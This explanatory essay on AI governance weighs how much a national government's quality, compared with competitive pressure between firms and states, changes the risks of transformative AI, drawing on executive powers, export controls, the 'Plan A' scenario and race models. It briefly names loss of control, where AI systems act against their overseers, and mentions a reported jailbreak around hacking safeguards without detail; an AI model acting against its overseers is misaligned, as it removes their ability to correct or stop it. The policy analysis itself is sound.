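# How much the quality of a national government can change the risks of transformative AI, compared with competitive pressure

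## What the question asks and how its two sides are defined

How much a national government can reduce the dangers of advanced AI is disputed in AI governance, the field concerned with the laws, institutions and company policies that steer the technology. Some people in the field think a good government could greatly reduce these dangers. Others think companies and states compete too hard for any one government to change much, and some think governments often start the competition or make it worse.

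On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a private letter to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The letter required Anthropic to get permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, as Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Officials had learned of a possible jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that keep Fable from helping with hacking. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later the department let selected organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Meanwhile OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, at first limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved.

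Another president's administration might have sent no letter, or might have acted under a statute and published its reasons. But it is unclear how much the letter changed the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had checked the reported technique and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of capability. If that is right (and Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so), the government removed a capability from one company's products while customers could still get it from a competitor. So even if another president had decided differently, the risk might have been the same.

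### Transformative AI and its risks

The wider dispute concerns transformative AI: AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution or more. The comparison is common among people with a hand in the matter. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *2028*, goes back to 1932 to find a peacetime US presidential race during a change of similar size. President Trump has remarked that many people expect AI to affect human development more than the industrial revolution did, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Four risks are at issue:

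- Loss of control: AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop them.
- Misuse: people use AI to do serious harm, for example to attack computer networks or to make biological weapons.
- War: AI, or the fear that a rival will get it first, makes armed conflict between states likelier or deadlier.
- Concentration of power: a small group uses AI to gain a control over society that nobody else can check.

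A government can lower one of these risks while raising another. In *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd (2026) wants a president who would slow AI development, but he concedes that government control of AI could concentrate power. He answers that governments will notice what AI can do anyway, which makes having a trustworthy government more important.

### Government quality

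Government quality covers four separate things: how well a government understands a problem, how far it aims at the public good, how well it can carry out its decisions (its state capacity), and how well voters, courts and legislatures can hold it to account.

A government can easily have some of these qualities without the others. In June 2026 the US government had plenty of state capacity, since it took a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people off the market with a single letter. Its understanding was in dispute, because Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and thought the whole thing was a misunderstanding. Accountability was weak because the letter was private, left out the details of the security concern, and used export controls in a way that raised legal doubts. Hadas Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, took the episode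 as evidence that the country has no consistent framework for regulating AI. The government's aims are the hardest part to judge. Protecting computer networks is a public purpose, but Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and an outsider cannot tell whether that dispute played any part. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

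The Biden administration had roughly the opposite trouble. Its executive order of October 2023 identified a problem and a remedy, requiring developers of the most advanced systems to share safety test results with the government. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, even though analysts at Brookings, a think tank in Washington, counted 298 AI bills there since 2017, 183 of them from after the launch of ChatGPT. The order rested on emergency powers, and the next president could cancel it. A government that can issue a rule but cannot make it last has less capacity than the rule suggests.

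Capacity also depends on Congress, since "the government" can include a legislature that wants binding rules and a president who does not. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the Democrats at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes that an ordinary bill needs to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which he thinks would be hard at present levels of concern. He still sees openings, such as measures already popular in both parties and bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

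### Competitive pressure and races

Competitive pressure is the gain an actor expects from moving faster than its rivals, or the loss it expects from moving slower. Both companies and states face it.

Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times its revenue in the same months of 2025 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Was this the AI election?*, 2026). A company growing at that rate has a lot to lose in a three-month pause. States compete for military and economic power. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Stokel-Walker reports in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026) that Vice President JD Vance has a similar worry about heavy regulation.

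Here, a race is a situation in which competitive pressure leads actors to accept more risk than they would if they could all slow down together. A company that would release a model just as early without rivals is being careless rather than racing.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose two companies in one country have each finished a model and could release it now or test it for three more months. If both test, each gets 4 units of benefit, counting profit and the lower chance of an accident. If both release now, each gets 2. If one releases while the other tests, the one that releases gets 6 and the other gets 0.

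Each company gets 2 units more by releasing, whether the other tests (6 instead of 4) or does not (2 instead of 0). This gain is the competitive pressure. Both companies therefore release and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both tested.

Unilateral restraint means slowing down or taking more care while rivals remain free to continue. In the example, a company that does this earns 0, which is why appeals to conscience tend to disappoint. A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor at once. It rules out the outcomes in which one company earns 6 and the other earns 0, leaving a choice between 4 each and 2 each.

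The June letter was not a common rule, because it stopped only one company. For about two and a half weeks, Anthropic was in the position of a firm practising unilateral restraint, though not by choice. The accord that Trump and leading AI companies signed in September 2026 is not a common rule either. The signatories promised internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee, which they want to convene by 31 January 2027, and Trump called the deal morally binding. But each company is still free to break its promises if the others do.

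A national government can impose a common rule on the companies in its territory because it can enforce the rule with courts, inspectors and fines, and no company can opt out and stay in business. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accusing both it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". It also quotes Senator Chris Murphy, who had such rules in mind when he said that regulation could "easily" solve the problem Coxon raised. Murphy's claim depends on all the racing being domestic.

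A government can't enforce its rules in another great power. We can add to the example a foreign company that no domestic rule reaches, keeping the value of everyone releasing at 2. If the foreign company's early release leaves each domestic company 1 unit worse off, the common rule still gives them 3, which is better than 2. If it leaves them 3 units worse off, they get only 1 and would have done better by racing. Even then, a government might reasonably want the rule because the public bears part of the accident risk, but the rule would be harder to defend.

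A government can still influence a foreign rival by negotiating or by restricting the sale of chips and chip-making machines. These measures change what the rival wants or is able to do, but they do not force it to obey, and any agreement needs its consent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *As vote nears, Trump’s AI gamble fuels economic uncertainty* (2026), Trump rejected calls to negotiate limits on the most advanced models with China's leader, Xi Jinping, though iDNES.cz reported that the two had agreed on the need for safety measures.

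Several writers separate the two rivalries in this way. McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, recommends regulating safety at home while making the American advantage over China as large as possible. In its forecast for 2027, *The Economist* suggests that sensible national rules could, with some luck, make very powerful AI arrive a little more slowly and safely, but it considers global cooperation unlikely (summarised in Polish in RMF24's *Te dwa zjawiska zdefiniują 2027 rok. Prognoza „The Economist”*).

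### The leader effect

The leader effect is the difference between what happens under a leader and what would have happened under the most likely alternative. For the United States in 2026, the natural comparison is with Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election. Nobody can observe what would have happened under Harris, so every estimate depends on a judgment about it.

The political scientist Stephen Benedict Dyson argues that leaders are interchangeable in routine business and in obvious emergencies, when anyone would respond the same way. Their personalities matter in situations between these two, where several courses of action look reasonable. A disputed jailbreak in a new model seems to be such a situation, but an AI disaster with many deaths probably would not be. If so, leaders have the largest effect while the danger is still debatable.

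Forecasts from 2024 show how hard the judgment is. Two very different administrations had already tightened controls on selling chip technology to China, and Scientific American's *How the Next President Will Determine the Future of AI* (2024) called it almost certain that the next president would keep using them, whichever party won. The expected difference was in reporting rules. Brookings thought Harris would keep Biden's AI order as a guide, while Trump had promised to rescind it, including its requirement to report test results.

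Campaign promises and a predecessor's record are some evidence of what a leader will do, but not very strong. By late 2026 Wiblin wrote about majorities in Congress for "restoring" the chip controls, which implies that the administration had loosened them. Brookings had expected the same administration to be deregulatory, but the administration sent the June letter, which Ghaffary and Eastland call the most significant US intervention so far in an AI company's operations.

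### Three questions that people confuse

The question "Does government matter for AI risk?" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it are often answering different versions.

Asking whether government matters at all means comparing a government that acts with one that does nothing. Two major models went offline because of one government letter, so governments can affect what companies do, and few people in the debate deny it.

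Another question is whether differences matter among the governments a country could actually get, which excludes the ideal one. A reader replying to Herd pointed out that prediction markets gave an over 80% chance that the next US president would come from a group of 10 to 20 known contenders. If all of them would do much the same, the choice among them could matter little even though government mattered enormously. Chip controls seemed to be an example of this until 2024.

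Asking whether those differences outweigh competition means comparing how much risk changes when one feasible government replaces another with how much it changes when competitive pressure rises or falls. The answer depends on how much one lets each side vary. Comparing the best feasible president with the worst, while letting competitive pressure vary only slightly, will make government look decisive, and the reverse choice will make it look trivial. The two causes also overlap. If a better government lowers risk by imposing a common rule, it does so by reducing competitive pressure, and the reduction in risk can't be cleanly divided between the two.

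Someone can answer "no" to the last question and "yes" to the one before it. They might believe that competition accounts for most of the danger and still think the choice of government is the part that voters can change.

### Which governments, and who wants to know

The United States and China come first because the leading AI companies and their strongest challengers work under their laws. The definitions fit China less well because it holds no competitive national election. Naming the most likely alternative to Xi is guesswork, so estimates of the leader effect there are weak. Xi's stated views are easier to find. Herd cites a 2026 speech in which Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and Ashley Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted him with Trump, who wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". A speech is evidence of what a leader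 understands, and perhaps of his aims, but it is little evidence of what officials will enforce.

Countries without leading AI companies have more limited ways to influence the risks of transformative AI. The Netherlands and Japan control machines that advanced chip factories need, so American export controls depend partly on their cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

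The people who ask this question have decisions to make. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults want their government to make keeping AI under human control a priority, although fewer than 0.5% of voters in a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues named AI or data centres as their most important issue. Some voters already distinguish between aims and capacity. Segye Ilbo's *美 민주당 지지층, 차기 대선 후보에 "AI 기업 선거자금 거부해야"* reports a survey of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states, in which 91% wanted a candidate to have a plan for AI and 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive law in the first year. These results call for some caution because a group that favours regulation presented them.

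Of the same voters, 83% wanted candidates to refuse money from AI companies. Donors have to choose between election campaigns and other work on AI safety. Officials need to know whether restraint at home would achieve anything or would only send business to a rival. The answer also affects what researchers should work on. If competition determines most of the outcome, agreements between states and cheaper safety methods deserve some of the effort that now goes into advising a single government.

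## The case that one national government can make a large difference

Some people in AI governance think the most useful thing anyone can do is get one government right, and they usually mean the American one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Only a few companies can build the most advanced models.
2. Most of those companies are subject to American law.
3. They need huge numbers of chips and very large data centres, which a state can find and count.
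4. A president can act within days in an emergency, without waiting for Congress.

If all four are true, a president who understood the danger and wanted to reduce it could restrain nearly every leading developer at once. The companies inside the United States would all be subject to the same rule.

### Why the companies can't easily hide or leave

Hardware matters so much because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a finished model can pass it on at almost no cost. Chips, however, are physical objects, and Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a handful of firms design AI chips (Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, for instance) and only a few factories can make them. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as entire power plants supply, so a company can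 hardly hide one.

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that a company probably couldn't escape strict American rules by moving abroad. It would have to take its chips, money, staff and models with it, and a president could block most of that without Congress. Moving a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells it. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a leading developer would need to move millions.

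If the company abandoned its hardware and started again elsewhere, it would need new chips from manufacturers that depend on American equipment and software, and Washington could threaten to cut those manufacturers off. The company would also lose its American bank accounts and investors, and access to every foreign bank that wants to do business in the United States.

This argument is fairly convincing, though Redwood has found no good estimates of where every company's computing power is. The argument relies on the fact that Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the main suppliers, have almost all of their AI data centres in the United States. If Redwood is right, the government can ignore companies that threaten to leave over a proposed law, as companies have done before. But making a company behave safely is much harder than keeping it in the country, and requires other presidential powers.

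### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group, surveyed those powers in its 2024 paper *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It concluded that the executive could not build a complete system of oversight without a new statute. Such a system would track and license AI hardware, track and license the creation of advanced models, and license their release. LawAI did find several laws that could each support part of this system, and it ranked the Defense Production Act first.

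The Act dates from the Korean War and gives the president power over private industry for the sake of national defence, a term whose definition Congress has repeatedly broadened. Under Title I, the president can make companies prioritise certain contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI suggests that the government could in theory allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or order the other developers to prioritise different work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the more drastic possibility that the government might take up so much of the available computing power that nobody outside its own project could train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

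When LawAI wrote, no president had tried anything like this, and nobody had used the allocation power since the Cold War. Presidents have traditionally used the priority power to get goods made faster. Officials used it that way for masks and ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and did not use it to stop anyone from making anything. LawAI concluded that very aggressive uses of these powers are unlikely even in a severe emergency. The Act also does not let a president simply take over an AI company. According to Redwood, the sections that would have allowed this have expired, and precedent requires the consent of Congress before a president seizes private property.

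Section 705 of the Act lets the president demand information from companies, and President Biden's AI order relied mainly on it when requiring developers to report safety test results. Whether that was lawful is disputed. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues from the text and history of the Act that Biden lacked the authority for some of the order's provisions. The LawAI memo argues that the objections critics had raised by 2024 were legally dubious, but concedes that the order was unusual. Officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry (the last one on AI was in 1994), whereas Biden wanted companies to keep reporting indefinitely.

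Section 708 has had less attention, although it is directly relevant to races. It lets companies make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits over actions taken under those agreements. LawAI mentions agreements to share safety standards, to pause, or to set how quickly training runs grow. In the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test or release, fear of an antitrust suit might stop them from agreeing to test. Section 708 would remove that fear but not the temptation to cheat, since a company that released early while the other tested would still get 6 units instead of 4.

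Most of the Act's powers, though not section 708, lapse unless Congress renews them. After the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, LawAI wrote that the most recent extension ran through September 2026. It also thought that powers designed for steel mills and tank factories were an awkward fit for a dispute about AI safeguards.

### Export rules

The Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 items that companies need a licence to export, either to any country or to certain ones. "Export" is defined so broadly that it can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. The department can also tell a single company by letter that something it plans to do needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires.

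Export controls are probably the fastest tool a president has. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent Nvidia a letter barring it from exporting certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. LawAI regards the department as quick and flexible, and it often is. But after the department issued a broader rule in October 2022, Nvidia modified its best chips to comply and sold them to China, and the department took a year to restrict the modified chips.

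The law has two large gaps. It generally doesn't cover published software, so a president can't use it to recall an open model that anyone may download. Trying to prevent publication could also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software on those grounds. LawAI thinks the government would have a better case with model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, because people can't read them and they only tell a computer what to do.

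The other gap is that an export rule doesn't directly forbid a company to train a dangerous model or to sell it to American citizens at home. Americans lost access after the letter of June 2026 because Anthropic switched its models off for everybody. Speakers on ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about technology and China, found it unclear how deemed-export rules could govern access to a model over the internet, and said it was hard to tell without seeing the letter.

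### Emergency powers and weaker tools

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared a national emergency can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The emergency must originate at least in substantial part outside the United States, but this isn't much of an obstacle in practice. Presidents had used the Act in 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the main emergency statute by the time of the 2024 memo. LawAI thinks a president might use the Act to require American developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or foreign developers to meet safety rules before selling in the United States.

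However, the Act exempts personal communications and "informational materials", and nobody knows whether courts would count model weights as exempt. The Act also doesn't cover purely domestic sales. Courts ruled against President Trump's use of the Act to impose tariffs, but Redwood considers that significantly different from using it to ban transactions, because tariffs are taxes and a ban is not.

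LawAI also considers several tools that would do less or that presidents are less likely to use:

- The government can attach safety conditions to its contracts, and courts would probably uphold them. A developer could avoid the conditions by giving up federal money.
- The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has made some companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data, but it has little experience with threats to national security.
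- A 1934 communications law lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices in an emergency, if they are suitable as navigational aids over more than five miles. It might conceivably cover data centres, but presidents have never used it.

The powers are therefore useful for stopping or delaying particular things quickly, but poorly suited to running a permanent system. A president who wanted to permanently require every developer to test every advanced model under published standards would need Congress.

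But one reason LawAI doubted that presidents would use Title I aggressively was that recent administrations had been hesitant to, and hesitancy varies between presidents. By late 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of Trump, was accusing him of creating the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime" for new models without explicit authority from Congress. If that is accurate, part of what restrained earlier presidents was caution rather than law. This supports the view that leaders matter, although the think tank described Trump's use of power as a danger.

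### Seth Herd on the 2028 primaries

Powers do little good if the president doesn't want to use them, so in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, Herd recommends electing a president from either party who is worried about AI. Americans already dislike the technology, and he expects job losses and hacking incidents to make them dislike it more. He thinks caution about AI will be part of most candidates' platforms by 2028.

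If every candidate in the general election promises to be careful, voters can't tell much from the promises about who means it. Herd therefore thinks the real choice comes in the primaries, where each party picks its candidate. He thinks people have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade good contenders. The timing matters because the forecasts he considers most careful put much of the probability of decisive AI progress in the presidential term from 2029 to 2033.

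He is confident that a president could act. He took inspiration from a 2026 post called "How the American Executive Could Control AI Companies", which he praises for listing many ways to do it, even without authorisation from Congress or going outside the law. Ordinary regulation seems to him too slow and clumsy. He expects the executive to take control first and Congress to ratify it afterwards, if it bothers to. The beginning could be very small. In an earlier post, *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, Herd imagined a couple of officials turning up at each leading company and politely asking to follow its progress. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.)

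Herd says that a concerned president could "easily" slow development and force safety measures. LawAI's survey supports the weaker claim that a president could easily interfere with AI companies, but would find it considerably harder to make the interference last and aim it at the right risks.

Several readers replied that voters don't care enough. One cited a poll in which a third of voters put the economy first, 7% named immigration and 4% foreign policy, while AI didn't appear on the list. Asked which party they agreed with on AI, 51% of voters didn't care or saw no difference, compared with around 20% on issues such as immigration and crime. This reader didn't expect AI to decide many primary votes.

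Another objection was that explaining the danger clearly to a president would achieve very little, because every successful politician has met many groups convinced that their own issue is the most important in the world, and the ones who last have learned to ignore such groups. The reader who raised it recommended starting with harms that people have already suffered, such as discrimination by hiring software. Someone else disagreed, arguing that a president who came to see AI as a threat to his own family's survival would act vigorously whatever voters thought and however much the companies spent on lobbying.

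Herd conceded that AI matters little to most voters now and said he should have made his argument more conditional. But he pointed out that voters' top concerns are so scattered that AI wouldn't need to be the top concern of many voters to match immigration. Even that would change what candidates say and whom they hire. He thinks candidates who keep saying they are worried about AI, and employ people who really are, tend to become worried themselves. If party elites choose the nominees in practice, advocates can try to persuade the elites. He compared the situation to January 2020, when it was easy to believe that governments would do nothing about COVID.

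Herd is right that 7% is a low bar, but fewer than 0.5% of voters in the poll mentioned earlier named AI or data centres as their top issue, so the share would have to grow at least fourteenfold. That could happen after a serious accident. Without one, persuading a few likely nominees and their advisers looks more realistic than making AI an issue that wins primaries.

### Telling beforehand which president is better

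Herd's plan also requires advocates to recognise a good candidate, which is hard. One of his readers reviewed the leading contenders and found that their policies often don't match their understanding of AI. In that reader's account, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposes an extreme moratorium on data centres but dismisses AI as a bubble. Vice President Vance expects AI to be very important and has read *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about losing control of it, yet he has tended to dismiss safety concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one AI safety bill and signed a weaker one a year later.

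Someone who wants to slow AI down might prefer a candidate who supports strict rules for different reasons. Herd thinks Ocasio-Cortez might be a good president on this issue, because strict rules meant to protect jobs would probably also delay AI capable of taking over. He is also somewhat hopeful about Vance, who has publicly changed his mind on important questions. Both views are guesses about what a person would do in office under pressures that don't exist yet.

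The 2024 election shows that such guesses can fail. The argument that Harris was the better candidate on AI risk rested mostly on the expectation that she would keep Biden's order, and it implied that the government would have less control over AI companies under Trump. It was right about the order but badly wrong about control in general, as the June letter showed. A speaker on ChinaTalk noted that Biden's administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on business. Trump's administration wasn't enforcing Biden's export controls on models, but it later introduced its own.

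One could also make a case for Trump. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that a deal on AI would need a right-wing president, just as, according to the saying, only Nixon, with his record as an anti-communist, could have opened relations with China. By this reasoning, a voter in 2024 who cared most about an agreement with Beijing should have preferred Trump. But he later rejected calls to negotiate limits on the most advanced models. So each argument was based on something true about a candidate but led to a prediction that was wrong or only half right. The difference between two presidents can be large even when nobody can say in advance which of them is safer, but then it gives voters little help in choosing between them.

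### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040* gives the most ambitious description of what good government could achieve, in a scenario called "Plan A". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Without decisive action, it would arrive in 2030. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that he wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

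In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the plan, a series of alarming AI releases in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it has lost control of events. Advisers still warn that if the US slowed down alone, China would overtake it, so the president proposes that both countries regulate AI together, and China agrees. According to the plan, China's agreement is plausible because Chinese leaders have similar fears about AI and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

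Under this plan, neither government would have to trust the other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them into data centres that inspectors from both sides could enter. The paper estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of all chips. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, but the paper estimates that it would take only a year or two to develop.

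The other 1.5% of chips are one reason the plan doesn't stop AI altogether. If a government hid them and used them to train a military AI, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, according to the plan's calculations. Agreements also break down over time. The Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms keep improving, and eventually someone could train a dangerous model on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

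In the scenario, the two countries set a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. Existing companies still train the models. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans, keep the systems inside guarded data centres, and use them to work out how to make stronger ones safe. Superintelligence follows in 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says it comes so soon after the previous stage only for the sake of the story, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure.

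The ten years of delay and the 98.5% estimate are therefore the authors' judgments. Much also depends on the president they imagine. Alexander calls this person a "hypothetical wise statesman president" and explains that America makes only good decisions in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while other countries behave as they realistically might. Later in the scenario, America also needs the political will to spend its new wealth well, which the authors hope trustworthy AI forecasters will help create.

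Readers noticed how much this assumes. The reader who brought up Nixon on Astral Codex Ten called it fantasy, though he hoped it was useful. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that American leaders would have to accept, by about 2028, that AI policy and rivalry with China are a single problem. He thought most politicians see them as separate, and that even such an important rivalry doesn't reliably determine American foreign policy. He also found it strange that the government never takes over the AI companies, which he thought would be popular and easy to explain. He believed the Defense Production Act already allows a takeover, but Redwood's reading of the law contradicts this.

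The expected benefit of Plan A depends on how likely the president is to propose it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the plan would lower the probability of catastrophe by 30 percentage points if it worked, that China would accept it half the time, and that an accepted deal would hold half the time. A president certain to propose it would then lower the probability by an average of 7.5 points (30 × 0.5 × 0.5) compared with one who would never propose it. That leader effect is very large for one person. But if the likely winner of an election has only a one in five chance of proposing the plan, the expected reduction is 1.5 points.

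A less ambitious agreement would not need such an exceptional president. Herd argues that the United States and China could reduce the worst pressures of racing with much simpler steps than Plan A, such as requiring safety measures at home and letting their AI companies talk to one another about how to keep the systems under control.

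## The case that competitive pressure leaves governments little room

Plan A needs a wise president, and many people doubt that even a wise one would have much choice. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some technologies give their owners a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. Actors that give up such a technology lose ground to actors that don't.
3. Leaders see this coming and adopt the technology, even if they would rather nobody had it. Voters, competitors or enemies eventually remove the leaders who refuse.
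4. So it makes little difference who governs.

On this view, changing the leader makes little difference because any alternative would have faced the same rivals. If Harris had won in 2024, she would still have faced competition from China's AI companies and pressure from American ones whose investors wanted growth. The argument also fits the history of the chip controls, which two very different administrations tightened. It holds even if nobody is greedy or stupid, so replacing bad leaders with good ones wouldn't solve the problem.

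### Determinism and the structure of international politics

The argument is a version of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and societies mostly adapt to it. People still have to decide to build the technology, but Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, has suggested a mechanism that makes the view more plausible, which he calls military-economic adaptationism. Societies can organise themselves and their technology in many ways, but military and economic competition eliminates the ways that leave them weak. The result can look inevitable even though people made choices at every step.

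Dafoe thinks that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending mainly on the scale. People's decisions matter to one company over one year, as when customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026 because officials sent a letter. But individual decisions may largely cancel out across the whole world over a century.

AI risk falls awkwardly between these scales. A three-year delay would be barely noticeable over a century, but someone might use the time to work out how to control the systems. So even if determinists are right that powerful AI will come whoever governs, governments might still affect how dangerous it is when it comes.

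Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) gives the best-known version of the argument as it applies to states. Waltz argues that because no authority above states protects them or enforces their promises, each must look after its own security, and it worries about how every change affects its position relative to others. States that do this badly suffer, and states copy what works for the successful ones. Over time, democracies and dictatorships come to behave more alike than their constitutions would suggest.

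But Waltz did not claim to predict what a particular government will do. A government can ignore the pressure and accept the consequences. His theory gives us good reason to expect restraint to put a country at a disadvantage, but we can't infer from it that no leader will accept that disadvantage, or how large it is for AI.

There is some support for the idea that rivalry affects technology policy. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of new technology, because they want to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. This fits the third step of the argument. However, states get most of their technology from abroad, and adopting something that already works elsewhere is a much easier decision than being the first to build something that might escape control.

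In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and China. They describe a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. AI could make the dilemma worse because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so each side has to guess how far ahead the other is.

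But they also give two reasons to doubt that the pressure is irresistible. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction, in which case they won't feel compelled to race for it. More importantly, the second step of the argument assumes that the winner will control the technology. A state that wins the race but loses control of what it built gains no advantage over anyone. Game theory can be used to study whether competition still pushes actors forward when winning might destroy them.

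### "Racing to the Precipice"

The best-known model of this problem comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model has five ingredients:

- The number of teams, n.
- Capability: how good each team is at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins, and when μ is small, a team can gain a lot by taking risks.
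- Safety, s: the precautions a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- Enmity, e: how much a team minds losing to another. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
- Information: what the teams know about their own capability and about everyone else's.

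The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose there are two teams, with μ = 1 and e = 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. If both take complete precautions, each wins half the time and gets 0.5 on average. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point, which raises its average payoff by about 0.01. The extra risk lowers that payoff by only 0.005, because the team would have won only half the time. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts safety, and its rival does the same.

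The teams stop cutting when the gain from a further cut equals the loss. A cut of size ε gains a team ε × s × e ÷ μ and loses it ε ÷ n, so they stop at s = μ ÷ (e × n), which here is 0.5. Both teams then face a 50% chance of disaster, and each gets 0.25 on average instead of the 0.5 they could both have had.

In this case, unilateral restraint requires a large sacrifice and achieves little. If one team returns to complete safety while the other stays at 0.5, the careful team wins only one time in eight. Its average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%. This is the situation the pessimists have in mind. A common rule requiring complete safety would remove the danger and double each team's original payoff.

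How much safety teams choose depends on what they know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, two teams with an enmity of 1 each set their safety at half their capability (when μ is below 2), so weaker teams take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the stronger team always wins, and it sets its safety equal to the gap in capability divided by the enmity. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 1, its safety is only 0.2. The weaker team would then have to give up all precautions just to tie, so it has no reason to try.

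These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for a few cases:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity and a larger μ both make the race safer, whatever the teams know. The other results are less robust. Extra teams always add danger when no team knows any team's capability, or when every team knows all of them. But if teams know only their own capability and μ is large, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams then take safety risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field.

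The surprising result that information is dangerous depends on the assumption that teams choose their level of safety once and never respond to each other. In the model, the losing teams' precautions also don't affect anyone, and a team that comes second gets nothing except the pleasure or pain of seeing someone else win. Real companies that come second still make a lot of money, so the model probably exaggerates the pressure on them.

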